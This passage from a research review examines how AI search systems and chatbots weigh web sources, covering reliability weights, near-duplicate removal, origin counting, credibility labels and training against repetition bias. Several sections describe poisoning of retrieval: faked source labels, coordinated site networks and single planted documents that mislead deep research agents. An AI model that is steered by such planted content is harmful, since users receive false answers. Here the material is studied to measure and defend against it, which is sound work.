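With four sources, one that agreed with the winning answer 90% of the time gets a weight of 4 × 0.9 − 1 = 2.6. A source that agreed half the time gets 1, so the first source can now outvote two of these. A source that agreed a quarter of the time, as it might by picking among four answers at random, gets 0. To answer a user's question, the system takes a weighted vote among only the most reliable sources that have something relevant.

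Hwang and colleagues report that their method consistently beat ordinary retrieval and simple majority voting when sources differed in reliability. They built the sources for these tests. In one version, each source was right either 10% or 90% of the time, and in another, reliability varied more smoothly around an average of 60%. They also applied the estimation method to real sources.

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) also scores sources by comparing their claims. It borrows from peer prediction, a branch of economics that studies how to reward honest reports when nobody can check the answers.

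Like ranking by links, these methods fail when most sources repeat a popular myth. The system then lowers the weight of sources that correct the myth, treating well-founded disagreement the same as baseless disagreement, and each further round can make this worse.

A small pilot in *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) shows how an informed minority can be outvoted. Thirteen AI agents answered 128 yes-or-no questions about passages of text, but only two of them had received a passage. A majority vote was right 68.2% of the time. None of five more complex ways of combining the answers did significantly better, and the best reached 72.2%. The single best agent, chosen using a few questions with known answers, was right 82.6% of the time. The researchers left the pilot out of their main analysis because of the missing passages, and results for AI agents may not apply to websites.

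### Fact-checking with curated evidence

The strongest sign that better sources improve answers comes from DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to rate political claims on the six-point scale of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which runs from "True" to "Pants on Fire". They tested the standard models on about 12,000 claims, and the models with reasoning or web search on about 6,000 of those.

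The researchers then gave the models a curated, searchable collection of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. For each claim, a model received the three, six or nine best-matching summaries. The right summary was among the top three 96% of the time.

The measure was macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model uses all six labels correctly. Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 from memory. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that GPT-4o's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90 with the summaries. The average improvement was 233%. Reasoning added only 0.06 where it helped.

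But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which was what the models had to predict. A model given the right summary only had to recognize it and copy the verdict. The result is good evidence that models use a reliable source when they get one, as Suzgun and colleagues also found for news. It is much weaker evidence that models can judge a claim from sound information when nobody has already published a verdict.

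Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, about four-fifths of the gain from the curated summaries, and adding the summaries to search raised it by another 0.16. The two Gemini models did worse with search than without it, and when they had search they almost never gave a link. Stanford reports that nearly 99% of the sources that the GPT models cited were "generally credible" by NewsGuard's standards, so reranking by credibility would have changed little for these models. They sometimes missed the right page, which a site rating can't identify.

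The study's models are from 2024 and early 2025, and most of the claims were old enough for fact-checks to be on the web. A curated collection will have nothing on many new or obscure claims. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a trade-off between a curated collection, which a service can trust but can't use to answer every question, and the open web, which has something on almost everything but varies in quality.

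### Faked labels, established outlets and the choice of weights

Once a rating affects ranking, publishers have a reason to manipulate it. When Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon gave false documents the labels of more trusted sources, their system was less able to lower the documents' ranking. Publishers on the web can easily imitate a local newspaper, even though faking another site's address is difficult. Yang and Menczer warn that propagandists could also publish fake reviews of news sites for models to learn from. A network of 150 sites can exploit methods that reward agreement by repeating the same claims across its sites.

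Human ratings are harder to game, because a journalist can look into who runs a site. But they are slow and expensive to produce, so new and small publishers wait longest to be rated. If unrated sites rank low, they will also find it harder to attract readers, which gives raters less reason to review them.

Established outlets already have an advantage in Google search. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* found that 1.9% of British outlets and 3% of American ones supplied half of the results. These outlets had higher median quality scores than the rest, at 0.78 against 0.70 in Britain and 0.83 against 0.71 in the United States. After the researchers accounted for popularity, however, quality scores had no relationship with how often an outlet appeared. Popular outlets tend to have better ratings, so weighting results by rating would often promote sites that Google already shows. This might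 still make answers more accurate, since those sites score better, but it would do little to promote a small site that has the correct answer.

Someone also has to choose the weights, and experts who agree that research is more reliable than blogs may disagree on whether to weight it twice as heavily. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give all government sources in their health collection a weight of 0.90, which would be a mistake for a question about a war that the government is fighting. Weights could vary by topic and country, but someone would have to justify each additional one, and companies don't usually publish their weights.

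### Labels for readers

Labels leave the ranking unchanged and let readers judge the sources, which avoids the problem of weights. In May 2026, NewsGuard announced that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". Only people who install NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, see the ratings. The extension displays a score beside each source the chatbot cites. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 with advice to "proceed with maximum caution".

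The announcement describes no change to how ChatGPT or Gemini chooses its sources. The label appears after the model has written its answer. A reader who sees the warning can discount the answer, but the label can't cover pages that influenced the model without being cited. It could also give readers false confidence when a chatbot cites a highly rated site for a claim the site doesn't support.

NewsGuard (2026) took the opposite approach in June with its chatbot, NewsGuard AI. The chatbot answers only from the roughly 12,000 sources that the company considers reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated, which in effect gives every other site a weight of 0. The approved list includes local news startups, single-author newsletters and opinion sites from across the political spectrum, which partly addresses the worry about established outlets. NewsGuard shares half of the revenue with the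 publishers it cites, so publishers can be paid only if NewsGuard considers them reliable. The launch announcement includes no accuracy figures for the chatbot.

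## Diversity: copies, independent sources and limits on near-duplicates

Source ratings apply to each page separately, so a ranker that uses them can still fill the top five results with versions of one press release. Diversity methods assess the chosen pages as a set and limit how much they overlap.

### Why copies are weak evidence

Suppose a user asks whether a company has cut jobs at a local factory, and the search finds seven pages. Two are by reporters who interviewed different workers, and both say yes. The other five say no, but they all took the story from one company press release. Assume that the two reporters and the press release are each right 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that yes and no were equally likely beforehand.

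If the true answer is yes, the chance of this pattern is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. If the true answer is no, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063. The probability of yes is therefore 0.147/(0.147 + 0.063), or 70%.

A model that treats the five websites as separate sources will calculate 0.7² × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0012 for yes and 0.3² × 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.0151 for no, so the probability of yes is about 7%. The same seven pages support opposite answers depending on whether the model counts pages or origins. An origin is whatever first produced the evidence, such as an interview, an experiment or a press release.

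Copies add evidence if the people who publish them check the story, but not if sites republish it automatically. Suppose each of the five websites would have caught and dropped a false press release 20% of the time. Then publication by all five is some evidence that the release is true, and the probability of yes falls from 70% to 43%.

*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* describes how people, too, can come to see a claim as widely supported after repeated exposure to one source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly points out that three AI agents that search the same documents may provide much less independent information than their three separate messages appear to.

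### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known way to reduce repetition in search results is maximal marginal relevance (MMR). Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it as a way to cut redundancy while keeping results relevant. The ranker first takes the page most similar to the question. It then adds pages one at a time, each time choosing the page with the highest value of

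β × (similarity to the question) − (1 − β) × (similarity to the closest page already chosen)

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much relevance counts compared with novelty.

Suppose β is 0.5 and the ranker has already chosen one copy of the press release. A second copy has a similarity of 0.88 to the question and 0.95 to the first copy, so it scores 0.44 − 0.475 = −0.035. A reporter's article has a similarity of 0.70 to the question and 0.30 to the first copy, so it scores 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, and the ranker chooses it next. Without MMR, the second copy would have ranked above the article.

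If β is above about 0.78, the second copy again outranks the reporter's article. But at 0.5, a page that barely concerns the question can outrank both. A page with a similarity of 0.45 to the question and 0.02 to the first page would score 0.215.

### When MMR finds better evidence

LangChain and LlamaIndex, two widely used toolkits for building retrieval systems, let developers turn on MMR with a single setting. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) found that MMR's value depends mainly on how repetitive the candidate pages are.

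Their main test used questions that each require two Wikipedia articles. When the candidates contained little repetition, MMR and similar diversity methods found less of the necessary evidence than ordinary similarity ranking. The researchers then added near-copies, made by shuffling the sentences of existing passages, while keeping the number of candidates fixed. The diversity methods started to do better than similarity ranking once between 0.12% and 0.30% of all pairs of passages were near-duplicates, or about 6 to 15 pairs in a pool of 100 passages. The test was deliberately hard for similarity ranking, because half of the copies came from the required articles.

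Answering one question required the articles "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Similarity ranking filled the top five with honours lists from 1925, 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) avoided the repeated lists but still missed "George V", choosing articles on Edward VII and the businessman Julius Meinl V instead. The researchers' own method, which lowers a page's rank when it closely resembles a better match, found both articles.

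Brouillette and colleagues propose using a diversity method only when the top results contain fewer distinct documents than the question needs pieces of evidence, so a question about a single fact never triggers it. That makes sense if the page with the fact is right, but the researchers planted copies, not false claims. The factory question asks for only one fact, yet a second independent source is still useful because any single page could be wrong.

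Results in other studies also depend on the collection. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) reports that MMR consistently lowered ranking quality in collections focused on one field. However, Cho and Lee point out in *RARE* that standard tests usually assume distinct documents, while financial reports, legal codes and patents repeat one another heavily. Such tests could therefore understate the value of removing near-duplicates from repetitive collections.

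### Wording, sites, viewpoints and origins

A ranker can require variety in several ways. The table applies four possible rules to the factory question.

| Rule | Effect on the seven pages |
|---|---|
| No two pages with similar wording | All five press-release pages can stay if each site has reworded the text |
| One page per website | All five stay, because they are on different sites |
| Two pages for each answer | Two say yes and two say no, which looks like a tie |
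| One page per origin | Two say yes and one says no, which gives the correct 70% |

Only the last rule fixes the calculation. The others can also remove good evidence. If the two reporters work for the same newspaper, a limit of one page per website drops one of their articles. If they discovered the same facts, their articles will probably be similar, so a method that compares texts, such as MMR, may treat the second as a near-copy even though it independently confirms the first.

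In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed that varied wording does not guarantee varied viewpoints. For 210 questions on controversial issues, they planted factually accurate documents that argued for only one side. Claude Opus 4.8 then answered each question from five documents. A second model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral.

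When the planted documents were all opposed, the average score was −0.325 with the five top-ranked documents, −0.148 with MMR, and +0.038 with a quota of two documents in favor, two against and one neutral. MMR included slightly fewer planted documents than the quota (0.90 versus 0.99 per question), so the number of planted documents can't explain its more slanted answers. When the planted documents were all in favor, the quota had no clear advantage over MMR.

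*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs its AI judge to decide whether sources are independent by where their evidence came from, however many outlets carry it. Two reporters at the same event count as independent if each gathered information firsthand. For medical claims, *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a follow-up report or subgroup analysis as part of the original trial, even if it was published separately.

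Whether two sources are independent can also vary by claim. Two articles about the factory might take the number of lost jobs from the same press release but rely on separate interviews about working conditions.

### What copies and varied documents do to answers

Copies do little to help a model find a fact that no page disputes. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could not answer from memory. Each question had supporting documents in five genres: news, blogs, social media, corporate text and encyclopedia articles. The table shows how often four small open models answered correctly when given one document or five.

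| Model | One document | Five exact copies | Five paraphrases | Five genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

The researchers repeated the test with 252 questions whose documents did not contain the answer's exact words, to check whether the extra documents had helped only by supplying that wording. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 41.7% with one document to 64.7% with five genres, compared with 42.9% with five exact copies.

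Ross and colleagues attribute the gain to the variety of genres, but some of it may come from including one particularly clear document. The five-genre set always contained an encyclopedia article. On a slightly different set of questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 82.4% correctly from an encyclopedia article alone, more than with all five genres. Llama 3.1 8B answered 84.6% correctly from the article alone, slightly below its 87.8% with all five. Social media posts were the hardest to use, although each had enough information for GPT-4o to find the answer.

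Every document in this experiment supported the right answer, so it measured how easily models extract a fact, not how models choose between conflicting claims.

The repetition experiments in *Whose Facts Win?* showed that copies matter more when the model has to choose. In GroupQA, Naphade's collection of disputed questions, distinct passages were more effective than paraphrases on Llama 3.1 70B when there were only one or two passages. Paraphrases became more effective only as the number of passages grew.

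Repetition also had less influence when the model started with one passage on each side. In that setup, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to distinct passages than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still responded more to paraphrases.

These results suggest that removing copies would do little harm on undisputed questions and could prevent errors on disputed ones. None of the experiments tested this by limiting the number of results from the same origin in a live search engine and measuring the accuracy of its answers.

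### How splitting a source adds influence

A system can create the same problem without finding any copies, because it usually cuts pages into passages before giving them to the model. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, measured the effect with four small open models. They gave each model the same 160 words from one document, which supported one answer to a yes-or-no question, either as one record or as four 40-word records in the same order.

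Splitting the text raised the probability of the supported answer by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of questions. In the opposite test, merging 160 words from four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

Part of this effect came from formatting, because four records have more headers and labels than one. When Liu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of records and the same total length, leaving some records empty, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13.3 points and were clearly above zero in 12 of 16 comparisons.

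The direction of the effect was less consistent in a test with invented products. Splitting four differently written texts from one advertising campaign into separate records helped the advertised product by 10 to 27 points with three models, but hurt it by 4 points with Mistral-7B. For texts from independent sources, the order of the records could matter far more than the grouping. With Qwen3-8B, separate records added 41 points in one order and subtracted 50 in the reverse order.

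The team also compared copies directly with independent sources. On questions with real web pages, Qwen3-8B chose a page's answer 32 points more often when it was given four copies of that page than when it was given one. With four different pages, the increase was 41 points, so the copies had more than three-quarters of the effect of separate sources.

The researchers labeled the copies and told the models to count records from the same source only once, but this reduced the copies' influence by at least five points in only three of eight comparisons. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend grouping pages before the model sees them. The system would remove exact copies, keep any new information in the other pages and give each group one record.

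### Identifying a shared origin

Grouping works only if the system can identify which pages share an origin, and this may not be possible from their text. If two websites both write, "The factory cut 40 jobs in March," one may have copied the other, or each may have interviewed different workers. Liu and colleagues prove that no rule based on text alone can always identify the origins if identical texts can have different ones.

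Mistakes in either direction change the answer. The next table repeats the factory calculation with the seven pages grouped in different ways.

| How the system groups the pages | Apparent origins for yes | Apparent origins for no | Probability of yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every page separate | 2 | 5 | 7% |
| Press-release pages in three groups | 2 | 3 | 30% |
| Correctly | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| The two reporters together | 1 | 1 | 50% |

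Software that compares exact wording misses rewritten copies. Liu and colleagues tried two such methods on 96 sets of advertising texts, each set written from one campaign brief, and neither method recognized any of the sets as having a shared origin. Comparing embeddings identified all 96, and also correctly treated the texts in 96 other sets as independent.

This was an easy test for embeddings because the texts followed templates and the independent ones covered different subjects, such as laboratory results and service data. On the web, two independent reports of the same event may be as similar to each other as an article and its copy. A similarity threshold low enough to catch rewritten press releases might also treat the independent reports as duplicates.

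A search system could look for other clues that articles share a source, such as a credit to a news agency, a link to an earlier article or the times of publication. But publishers can leave out a credit or invent one. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* found that a claimed source changed how much weight models gave to evidence even when the claim was unverified.

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) describes a system that tracks origins explicitly. It borrows from the Islamic study of hadith, in which scholars assess a report by the chain of people who passed it on. The system gives extra credit for agreement only when the chains are separate. It correctly withheld that credit in eight control cases, including one where the chains shared an earlier source.

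However, the system treated texts in two of its three collections as independent because they came from separate editorial communities or from different authors and publishers. Different publishers can still rely on the same original source, as the five websites in the factory example do.

### False balance

Forcing variety in search results can bring false views into answers to settled questions. A ranker designed to show both sides will promote pages that deny a well-established fact, and the model may then describe the fact as disputed.

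Naphade's method of collecting evidence shows how this could happen. To study conflicting pages, Naphade turned each question into two opposite statements and searched for both. For example, the question of whether vaccines cause autism would become "Vaccines cause autism" and "Vaccines do not cause autism". The final collection averaged 4.5 passages per question for yes and 4.7 for no. This balance is useful in an experiment, but a search engine that did the same would make the two answers about vaccines look equally well supported.

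Naphade nevertheless suggests retrieving dissenting views, because repetition had less influence on models that were shown a contradiction. This could help when the dissenting page is right, but on a settled question it would usually give the model a false claim.

Yang and colleagues' quota carries the same risk. If the 20 best matches don't include two documents on each side, the system searches down to the 50th result to find them. Its classifier identifies which side a document takes but doesn't check whether the document is right. The researchers tested the quota only on questions without a generally accepted answer, so their results don't support using it for settled ones. On the questions they tested, with no planted documents, the full method (the quota plus an instruction to weigh both sides) raised ratings for coverage of the arguments from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5 but barely changed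 ratings for accuracy.

A system could apply the quota only to contested questions, but it would first have to decide which questions are contested. Someone who wants to spread doubt about a settled fact could publish enough pages to make it look contested.

The best reply to the objection is to limit how many pages share an origin, regardless of the opinions they express. Many pages that link vaccines to autism rely on a 1998 paper by Andrew Wakefield, which *The Lancet* retracted in 2010. A limit of one page per origin would keep only one of those pages. It would keep the large studies that found no link, because different teams collected their own data. It would not require including any page that supports the link.

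This reply doesn't remove the risk entirely, because a limit on origins frees places in the top k that the ranker may fill with inaccurate pages. For example, accurate reports of an election result may all go back to one official count. If the ranker keeps only one of them and fills the other places with blogs that each guessed wrong independently, the model will receive more wrong pages than before, so leaving those places empty would be safer.

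Origins also differ in reliability, so their votes should not count equally. Suppose the official count is right 99% of the time and three independent blogs, each right 60% of the time, all contradict it. A simple vote by origin would go against the official count by three to one. But the odds in favor of the count start at 99 to 1, and the three blogs together reduce them by a factor of only 1.5³, or about 3.4, so the count is still about 97% likely to be right. A limit on origins therefore works best with a measure of reliability, such as the source weight r(s).

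## Training models to be skeptical of sources

Reranking by source and limiting copies both change which pages a model reads. Developers can also train the model to better judge whatever pages it reads. This could help even when the only page on a subject is false and reranking can't provide a better one.

### What skepticism means

A skeptical model discounts a claim according to how likely its source is to be wrong. Suppose a model gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, then reads a page that makes the claim. If the site gets such matters right 95% of the time, the chance should rise to 68%. If the site is right only 60% of the time, it should rise to 14%. A gullible model would accept the claim from either site, and a model that distrusts everything would stay near 10% in both cases.

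Several other behaviors are easy to mistake for skepticism. A model that refuses to answer does so whether the page is right or wrong. A caveat can leave a false claim in place, as Meta AI's did in the story about Ukrainian soldiers in France. Morgan Wack told NPR that such warnings are better than nothing but of limited use if readers must first scroll past repeated disinformation. A model that relies on its memory instead of retrieved pages ignores good pages along with bad ones, which is why Qwen3-8B named footballers' old clubs. A model that rejects a false premise corrects the user's question and may not have judged any page.

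A good test has to distinguish skepticism about sources from refusing every question. In one task from *The SMeL Test*, the model receives a factual question and a single untrustworthy text, such as fan fiction, that answers it. The correct response is to abstain, so a model that refused every question would get a perfect score. Another task supplies two sources and expects the model to follow the more trustworthy one, so the same model would fail.

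### Teaching a model to ignore repetition

*Whose Facts Win?* presents a fine-tuning method meant to reduce models' tendency to switch to a less credible source's claim when that claim appears twice. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task. Schuster and colleagues used two copies of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. Training adjusts only a small set of weights added to one copy, called the student, while the other copy, called the teacher, never changes.

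Each training example consists of two prompts about the same pair of conflicting tables. The first prompt shows each table once, and the second repeats one of them. Training pushes the student to answer both prompts as the teacher answers the first. The quantity to make small is

L = 0.2 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, no repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, no repetition ‖ student, repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 0.30 without repetition. The student initially does the same, but gives A a probability of 0.64 when A's table appears twice. The first term of L is then 0, D in the second term is 0.238, and L is 0.19. If training lowers the student's probability with repetition to 0.40 and raises the one without repetition to 0.32, L falls to about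 0.02.

The researchers trained on 1,500 conflicts about 12 invented entities, with newspapers and individuals as the sources. They trained for another 200 steps on the first term alone to preserve the model's original preferences. They tested the student on the other 361 entities and on two kinds of source it had not seen in training: government agencies and social media users. They also prompted the model to consider the sources, so the results below reflect both training and prompting. The figures are percentage points, averaged over seven training runs.

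| Conflict | Shift caused by repetition, before and after | Preference for the government version without repetition, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 → 9.55 | 29.6 → 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 → 7.2 | 3.4 → 9.1 |

The top row shows the main result: training cut repetition bias by 79.2% while keeping 72.5% of the original preference. Before training, repeating the unsourced version reversed the model's preference for the government version. After training, the model still preferred the government version by about 12 points despite the repetition.

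This method preserves whatever preferences the teacher had, so it can't teach a model which sources deserve trust. A teacher that favored unreliable newspapers would produce a student that favored them more consistently. The method might also teach the student to undervalue real confirmation, since two accounts that agree are sometimes independent. Schuster and colleagues tried it on only one small model, with invented tables and two answer options, and they point out that deleting duplicates would have worked in that setting. Deleting duplicates is harder on the web, but nobody knows whether the training would work there.

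### Training with reliability labels

Another approach is to tell the model how reliable each source is and train it to use that information. Pan and colleagues did this in 2024 and called it credibility-aware generation. Fact-checking systems now often attach a label such as HIGH or LOW to each piece of evidence, so their developers have to decide how a model should use it.

Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, propose that the text of the evidence should decide the verdict (supported, refuted or not enough information), and that the HIGH and LOW labels should affect only the model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence. To test this rule, they swapped the labels, kept every text and source name the same, and compared the answers.

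Confidence and requests for more evidence nearly always moved in the intended direction. But the swap changed 4% to 23% of the Qwen3 models' confident verdicts, depending on the model and test. The figure reached 50% in one test of Veri-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to check claims.

Whether these changes are errors depends on what skepticism should do. In one case, two figures from ice.gov supported a claim that U.S. immigration authorities had removed thousands of gang members. When the labels dropped from HIGH to LOW, the model switched from "supported" to "not enough information". Under the definition of skepticism used here, that can be the right response to evidence from a source that is often wrong. Most of the changes were of this kind, and Su and colleagues accept that a reasonable rule could allow them. Switches between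 "supported" and "refuted" are harder to defend, and they made up 13% to 40% of the changes in the main test.

Ordinary training on fact-checking can make models depend more on the labels. Su and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with rewards for giving correct verdicts, citing evidence and following the answer format. None of the rewards explicitly involved the labels. In the main test, the share of verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0% for the 8-billion-parameter model, and its accuracy fell from 67.0% to 65.1%. This may be because every claim with a LOW source in the 311-claim training set was false, so a model could earn rewards by treating the label as the answer.

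To reduce the labels' influence, the researchers showed the model each training claim twice, once with the original labels and once with the labels swapped, and rewarded the same verdict both times. This cut label-driven changes by 7% to 35% in four of six tests for the 4-billion-parameter model, without lowering its accuracy. It had no detectable effect on the larger model. Even in the smaller model, it reduced only switches to and from "not enough information", not the more serious reversals.

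Writing the rule into the prompt made the results worse. Label-driven changes rose in 14 of 15 comparisons, and for the trained 4-billion-parameter model in the main test they rose from 8.9% to 20.0%. Almost all of the increase came from switches to or from "not enough information". The same prompt told the model to ask for more evidence when it had only low-rated sources, so the model may have been following that instruction.

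### Research agents and planted pages

A single false document can mislead deep research agents, which run many searches and write a report, even though they seem to have more chances to catch a false page than a chatbot that searches once. *DRNOISE* (2026) added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer outright, while leaving the true records and the search tool unchanged. Accuracy fell by 66 to 88 percentage points for the four models that had done well without the document.

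The agents may rely on bad sources even when the underlying models can recognize them. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) planted documents that supported false conclusions and counted how many reports endorsed those conclusions. When models checked the documents separately, they consistently classified them as misleading, but agents still adopted the documents' conclusions during long research tasks. Pradhan and Goley found the same gap with impossible statistics. Training a model to detect bad sources may achieve little unless it also learns to check sources while working on other tasks.

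Defenses applied before and after the agents did their research reduced the number of false conclusions they adopted, but did not eliminate them. The source's apparent authority and the document's style mattered, while the document's rank in the search results had limited influence. This suggests that reranking would not solve the problem, at least when the false page stays in the results.

### Asking the model to look again

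Prompting takes far fewer resources than training, and users can do it themselves. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that he asks chatbots to take a "second whack" at a question by rechecking the evidence and sources. In his experience, the second response is usually better.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version of this idea in *ConflictScore*. Their system splits an answer into claims and checks each one against every retrieved page. It flags any claim that at least one page supports and at least one contradicts, then shows the model these conflicts and has it answer again. They tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, with two answer options and ten pages from Google for each question.

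| Model | Accuracy with an ordinary prompt | Gain from advice on using evidence | Gain from answering again after seeing the conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.2% | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 1.3 points | 2.4 points |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9% | 1.5 points | 2.3 points |

On questions with conflicting pages, the second attempt corrected more answers than it made wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 mini corrected 16 of its 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of its 207 right answers to wrong ones. This supports Caulfield's advice, although his request doesn't include a list of where the pages disagree.

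The researchers also asked gpt-oss-20b to rate how trustworthy the pages were before it answered again. Accuracy rose only from 85.03% to 85.19%. TruthfulQA has about 800 questions, so the gain is one or two more right answers and could easily be chance. The conflict feedback had already raised accuracy by 2.4 points, which left fewer errors to correct. The trial is too small to rule out a benefit, but it gives little reason to expect that simply asking a model to rate its sources will help much.

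Better source judgment would have to stop a model from abandoning a correct answer because misleading pages contradict it. In one case, a model first answered correctly that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. On its second attempt, it changed its answer, citing "multiple authoritative documents" that described chewing as illegal. Rereading misleading pages can make a model more confident in their false claims.

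Telling models to be balanced had even less effect. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues asked for 100 short reports based on conflicting pages. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the share of claims that some pages supported and others contradicted was 51.3% with a plain prompt and 50.2% with detailed rules about hedging and attribution. With Qwen3-32B, the detailed rules raised the share from 53.9% to 55.8%. The scoring may partly explain these results, because a fair sentence such as "one site says yes and another says no" can be split into two claims, each of which appears to take a side.

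### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. When NPR asked about its results in August 2026, OpenAI cited its Model Spec, under which the assistant should "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". In October, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

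In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old in practice but notes that the list of risks now includes manipulation by third parties. This would presumably cover a web page written to mislead a chatbot.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior, and states that it plays "a crucial role in our training process". Anthropic told NPR that it designs Claude to "note when claims are disputed or when sources may conflict". According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies more on rules and Anthropic more on character.

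These aims are reasonable, but the hard part of following them is knowing which sources are reliable. A written aim is also weak evidence of how a model will behave. Su and colleagues found that models broke a rule more often when the prompt stated it plainly than when the prompt left it out.

### When the question itself is false

A model can doubt a claim without knowing the right answer. Suzgun and colleagues tested this with questions based on real BBC stories, changing one detail in each question. One asked what share of Project 2025's policies the White House had started or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The article gave 53% but attributed the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. Each question had six options, including "Insufficient information to answer".

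Four chatbots scored 19% to 70% on questions involving a false detail, after scoring 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same service. The researchers also checked how often each model, in its reasoning, pointed out or corrected the false detail.

| Model | Detected the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
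| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The model that was best at detecting the trick was therefore not the most accurate. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that Grok's search often found the right facts even when Grok missed the trick, while Claude detected the trick but then chose a wrong option. That explanation depends on what counted as correct. The paper says in one place that a model could succeed by recovering the true facts, but in another it defines accuracy as the rate of abstaining. If only abstaining counted, a model that refused every question would have scored 100%, and Grok's higher accuracy would be little evidence of how well its search worked.

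Detecting a false premise helps the user even when the final answer is wrong, because the user at least learns that something is off. Detection also didn't obviously lower scores on ordinary questions, where Gemini 3 Pro tied with Grok for the best score. But the test covered only four models, with 100 English questions each, and the researchers describe it as suggestive.

Chatbots did much better on a cruder false premise in NPR's test. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NewsGuard had already fact-checked that story, whereas a misattributed percentage is unlikely to have its own fact-check.

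### True claims from obscure or low-rated sources

Training a model to reject inaccurate pages will also make it reject some accurate ones. Suppose 1,000 questions each have only one relevant page, from an unfamiliar site, and 150 of the pages are inaccurate. A model that rejects 60% of the inaccurate pages and 10% of the accurate ones avoids 90 false answers and loses 85 true ones. If only 50 of the pages are inaccurate, the same model avoids 30 false answers and loses 95 true ones. In that case, the skepticism is worthwhile only if a false answer does about three times as much harm as a true answer does good.

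Caulfield described cases where the only page debunking a conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and a chatbot found and summarized it. A model that had learned to distrust unfamiliar foreign sites might have ignored that page. Judging credibility by agreement has a similar weakness. *CrEst* (2025) estimates a document's credibility from its similarity to the other documents the model receives, assuming that credible documents tend to resemble one another. In the factory example, the five versions of the press release would probably look more credible than the two reporters' articles.

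In one case from Su and colleagues' data, distrusting a source led the model to the wrong answer. The false claim was that nobody had practiced social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. Part of the evidence was a Facebook page on which the church's senior pastor mentioned social distancing. The trained 4-billion-parameter model judged the claim supported when that page was labeled LOW and correctly judged it refuted when the label was HIGH, with 95% confidence in each case. This happened in all five training runs.

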